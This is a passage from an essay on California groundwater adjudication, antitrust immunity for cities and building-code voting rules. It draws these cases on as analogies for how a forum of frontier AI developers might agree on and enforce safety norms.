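Hawthorne's main argument relied on a 1935 amendment to California's Civil Code. In that state, someone who openly takes water that belongs to others for five years can gain a permanent right to it, called a prescriptive right. Under the amendment, nobody could gain such a right against a city. Hawthorne claimed that its share of the basin had become fixed in 1937, and that private users who expanded later could not reduce it. It calculated that this share was now 3,170 acre-feet.

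Hawthorne also wanted the court to measure rights up to 1945, when the lawsuit began, instead of 1949, because the earlier date gave the city a larger share of the total. Its right would be only 1,674 acre-feet, based on its best five years before the lawsuit. Using 1949 raised that right by about 12 percent, but it raised the rights of industrial users by about 60 percent.

The court agreed that the other parties' settlement did not bind Hawthorne, and that it had to determine the city's rights as if there had been no agreement. Hawthorne still lost, because under California's case law a right depended on how much water a user had taken, not on a share fixed at an early date. The court also thought the appeal was unfair. Hawthorne had stood aside for more than 11 years while others paid to establish the facts, then asked to have only its own rights recalculated, although changing them would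 affect everyone else's.

A court could therefore hold Hawthorne to the limit only because the law already supported the formula the other users had chosen. A legislature would have to pass a law supporting an AI forum's norm before a court could hold a company to it.

The other party to appeal was a private company, Edward Sidebotham & Son. It put its use at about 188 acre-feet a year, but repeatedly told the state's engineers that the amount was no concern of the referee. A party that claims a water right has to prove it, so the company ended up with no water right. Hawthorne, by contrast, resisted the limit but apparently not the measurement, and the referee had a history of the city's wells, including the ones it had abandoned.

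In Raymond Basin, the only holdout was a private utility, the California-Michigan Land and Water Company. Three holdouts are too few to show whether cities or companies refuse more often, but they show that public ownership does not guarantee cooperation.

### Water rights that nobody could take from a city

Hawthorne may have been right about the 1935 amendment. The appeal court did not decide whether the amendment protected cities in an overdrawn basin, and the California Supreme Court did not settle the question until 1975, in *City of Los Angeles v. City of San Fernando*. It held that nobody, whether a company or another city, could gain a prescriptive right to a city's water while the amendment applied.

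The earlier Raymond Basin case had not settled the matter because no party had a reason to raise it. The amendment did not cover the private utility that appealed. The cities could have claimed the amendment's protection, but they waived it because they wanted the court to uphold the settlement.

Suppose a city has long used 8,000 acre-feet a year from a basin that can safely supply 10,000, and a factory then starts taking 4,000. Under the formula used in Raymond Basin and West Basin, each would cut its use by a sixth, leaving the city with 6,667 and the factory with 3,333. If nobody can take the city's older right, the city keeps its 8,000 and the factory gets 2,000. The city then has little reason to accept the same percentage cut as the factory, and the factory has more reason to offer it something.

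The 1975 decision also reduced the incentive to pump more water in order to claim more later, at least where the claim would reduce a city's rights. The court had noted that the older formula could encourage a "race to the pumphouse". The current text of California Civil Code section 1007 gives the same protection to water that a public utility has dedicated to public use, but not to industrial users or farms.

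West Basin's users settled when cities and companies seemed to have similar rights, which probably made a single formula easier to accept. Members of an AI forum could find it harder to agree if a law favored some of them. For example, a developer that had already won an exemption for its type of model would have less to gain from a common rule.

### Six differences

A city cannot move away from the aquifer it uses. A refinery could move at great expense, but a private water company depended on its local pipes and customers almost as much as a city did. Members that have to stay will suffer if the talks fail, and they can't win concessions by threatening to leave. Inspectors know where their wells are, and the local court always has jurisdiction over them. By contrast, an AI company can train a model in another country or withhold a product from a place whose rules it dislikes. A forum may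 have to weaken a norm to keep such a company, and one country's inspectors and courts may not be able to pursue it abroad.

Competition between members probably matters more. Hawthorne and Torrance wanted the same water, but neither could win the other's residents as customers by pumping more. They could also compare pumping records without revealing anything useful to a business rival. Some companies in the basin did compete, but water was probably a small part of their costs. An AI norm would restrict the product itself, so a developer that complies may lose customers to one that doesn't. It also has good reason to withhold its test results from a forum that includes its rivals. But competition can help with enforcement, because a company that has delayed its own model has a strong motive to report a rival that broke the rule.

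Cities also last longer than most companies. Even a bankrupt city, as Detroit was in 2013, still needs water and still has to deal with its neighbors. A company that may fail or be bought has less to fear from future retaliation. In the two-developer example, a company that released early gained 1 unit at once and lost 10 in every later round. If releasing early gained it 50 units instead, the threat of retaliation would deter only a company that put the chance of each further round above five in six. Promises from companies with short horizons are therefore less credible, and these companies need more frequent inspection. Late penalties also deter them less, since a court cannot collect a fine from a company with no money left.

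Public records laws make cities easier to check than companies. Residents and reporters can usually obtain a city's contracts and attend its council meetings, and they can use what they learn to sue. A private company can keep most of its records private unless a law or a contract requires otherwise, as Sidebotham tried to do. But openness can make agreement harder to reach, because negotiators may not want their constituents to watch them make concessions. The San Gabriel negotiators finished their agreement in a hotel rather than at a public meeting.

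A city's negotiators answer to a council elected by the people who pay for the water and drink it, so those who save money by overpumping will also suffer if the basin fails. A company's negotiators answer to executives and shareholders, who may never meet the people its product harms. But an executive can often commit a company faster than a city attorney can get a council to approve a deal, and a newly elected council may regret what the old one signed. Voters can punish officials for breaking an agreement, but they can also reward them if breaking it keeps water bills low.

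Lastly, companies and cities differ in how easily they can pass on costs. A city can raise water rates or taxes, and a private water company can ask its state regulator for higher rates, but a refinery has to sell gasoline at about the same price as its competitors. Members that can recover their costs can accept stricter limits and pay for better inspection, but a fine may not deter them much if their customers pay it. A member may also be able to afford a norm and still reject it, as Hawthorne did. At 1952 prices, replacing the 1,288 acre-feet that Hawthorne wanted beyond its right would have cost about $13,000 a year more than pumping them, or roughly 40 cents for each of its 33,000 residents in 1960.

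Although private, West Basin's water companies were closer to cities than to AI developers because they had captive customers and fixed territories. Mixed membership makes it harder to share costs. Blomquist and Ostrom point out that identical users can split the bill equally, whereas users with different interests need a rule designed for their own case. West Basin's users managed to design one because they could all measure their stake in acre-feet, but developers of open and closed models have no such common unit.

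### Why antitrust law trusts cities more than companies

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Town of Hallie v. City of Eau Claire* (1985) directly compares municipalities with private parties. Eau Claire, Wisconsin, had built a sewage treatment plant partly with federal money, and four neighboring towns had no other plant to use. The city refused to treat the towns' sewage. It would serve landowners there only if a majority in their area voted to join the city and the landowners used the city's sewers. The towns wanted to collect and transport sewage themselves, and they sued Eau Claire, alleging that it was using its monopoly on treatment to gain another on collection and transport.

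The Supreme Court ruled for the city. Wisconsin's laws let cities run sewage systems and decide which areas to serve, and it was foreseeable that a city with those powers would restrict competition. That satisfied the requirement for a clear state policy. A state must actively supervise private companies that restrict competition under state law, but the Court rejected the towns' argument that it also had to supervise the city.

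The Court reasoned that supervision provides evidence that someone is carrying out the state's policy rather than pursuing private profit. A private party may be presumed to act mainly for itself, while courts can presume that a municipality, as part of the state, acts in the public interest unless someone shows otherwise. The Court saw little danger that a city would join a private price-fixing scheme. A city might favor its own residents over the rest of the state, but requiring a clear state policy kept that risk small. The Court added that cities are more exposed to public scrutiny than companies, and that voters can remove city officials.

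A city's exemption from state supervision does not extend to a forum of companies. In the 2015 case about North Carolina's dental board, the U.S. Supreme Court explained that cities are exempt because they answer to voters, govern many parts of the economy and have no private interest in fixing prices. A body run by competitors usually has none of these features. The dental board still needed supervision even though it had to follow the state's open-meetings and public-records laws. An AI forum that published its minutes would be easier to check, but publishing them would not qualify it for a city's exemption.

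Pressure from a city can sometimes protect companies from antitrust claims under state law. In 2002, bars near the University of Wisconsin in Madison agreed to end weekend drink specials after the city threatened stricter rules, and customers sued them for fixing prices. Wisconsin's highest court sided with the bars in 2008. According to the Wisconsin Legislature's *133.03 Annotation*, the decision made private parties eligible for immunity when they act together under municipal pressure "bordering on compulsion". The decision interprets Wisconsin's antitrust law, so it would not protect developers from a federal antitrust lawsuit.

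### Reserving the vote for public officials

Building codes combine industry knowledge with public authority in another way. The International Code Council, a private association, publishes model codes that most American states and cities adopt in some form. Anyone, including manufacturers and home builders, can propose a change or argue about it at a hearing. But for most of the codes, only the council's government members, mainly officials who enforce building rules, cast the final votes. Under that rule, the steel companies in the plastic conduit case could not have packed the final vote.

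Industry can still influence what happens before the vote. In October 2019 The New York Times reported that the council had an undisclosed written agreement with the National Association of Home Builders. The agreement guaranteed the builders four of the 11 seats on each of two important committees, so they needed only two allies for a majority. Government members needed a two-thirds vote to overrule a committee that had rejected a proposal.

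Later that year, an unusually large number of city officials voted on the energy code and approved several stricter rules that a committee had opposed. Builders and gas industry groups appealed. The council kept most of the new rules but dropped a few, including one that required new homes to have wiring ready for electric appliances. In 2021 the council's board moved the energy code to a different procedure, in which committees make the final decision and government officials hold about a third of the seats.

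The reserved vote produced rules that the builders had fought, but the council's board had the power to change the voting procedure and used it after an outcome that powerful participants disliked. A law that gave an AI forum a public role would be more durable if it specified who votes, instead of leaving that to the forum's bylaws. Hassabis's proposed board, with its majority of independent experts, resembles the code council's arrangement, except that city officials have an employer outside the industry, while many AI experts hope to work in it.

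### When towns behave like companies

Towns can be self-interested too. They compete for employers, shoppers and wealthy residents for the tax revenue they bring. Eau Claire used its treatment plant to make its neighbors' residents join the city, much as a company might use one product to sell another. In a 1991 case about billboards in Columbia, South Carolina, a newcomer accused the city of conspiring with an established local company to keep it out. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a city would keep its antitrust immunity even if it had conspired in this way.

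Elections can also shorten a city's planning horizon. A mayor who faces voters next year may prefer cheap water now to a full aquifer in twenty years. Cities' climate pledges are comparable to AI companies' safety pledges, since both are voluntary promises about a distant harm. In 2020 the Brookings Institution examined the 100 largest American cities and found that 45 had set greenhouse gas targets and measured a baseline. About two-thirds of the cities it could assess were behind their targets, even though cities hold public meetings and elections.

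AI developers also have some advantages over West Basin's water users. There are few of them, and they deal with one another repeatedly, through the Frontier Model Forum and with every new generation of models. Anyone with an account can test many of their released models, whereas a water user could not inspect a neighbor's well. The developers are also much richer than a small city, so a month of testing might cost them a lot of revenue but would not usually threaten their survival.

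### AI developers on the six points

The table compares frontier developers with towns in a water basin. The last column is inference.

| | Frontier developers | Likely effect on an AI forum |
|---|---|---|
| **Leaving** | They can move some work abroad but need large data centers and American and European customers | Rules tied to sales are harder to escape than rules tied to where a company trains its models |
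| **Competition** | They sell similar products to the same customers | Companies agree on weaker norms and share less, but report one another more readily |
| **Time horizon** | They plan years ahead but may believe the next few models will decide who wins | Promises are least reliable when a company thinks it is about to take the lead |
| **Records** | Frameworks are increasingly public, while most test records remain private | Inspectors need a legal or contractual right to see the records |
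| **Accountability** | Executives answer to boards and investors, and a foundation or trust helps choose directors at OpenAI and Anthropic | People outside the company have little say unless a public body represents them |
| **Passing on costs** | Cheaper open-weight models limit what they can charge | A norm is easier to accept if it binds all the main competitors |

The main differences between developers and towns are that developers compete more directly and can hide more. Differences in competition may help explain why the nuclear operators' institute seems to have achieved more than the early Responsible Care program, although the operators also had a strict federal regulator.

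A legal duty on every developer selling in a market would ease the problem of competition, and inspectors with a right to see test records could do some of what public records laws do for cities, even if the results stay confidential. Voters are harder to replace, because people harmed by an AI model usually have no vote in the company that built it, whereas Hawthorne's residents could have removed a council that ruined their water supply.
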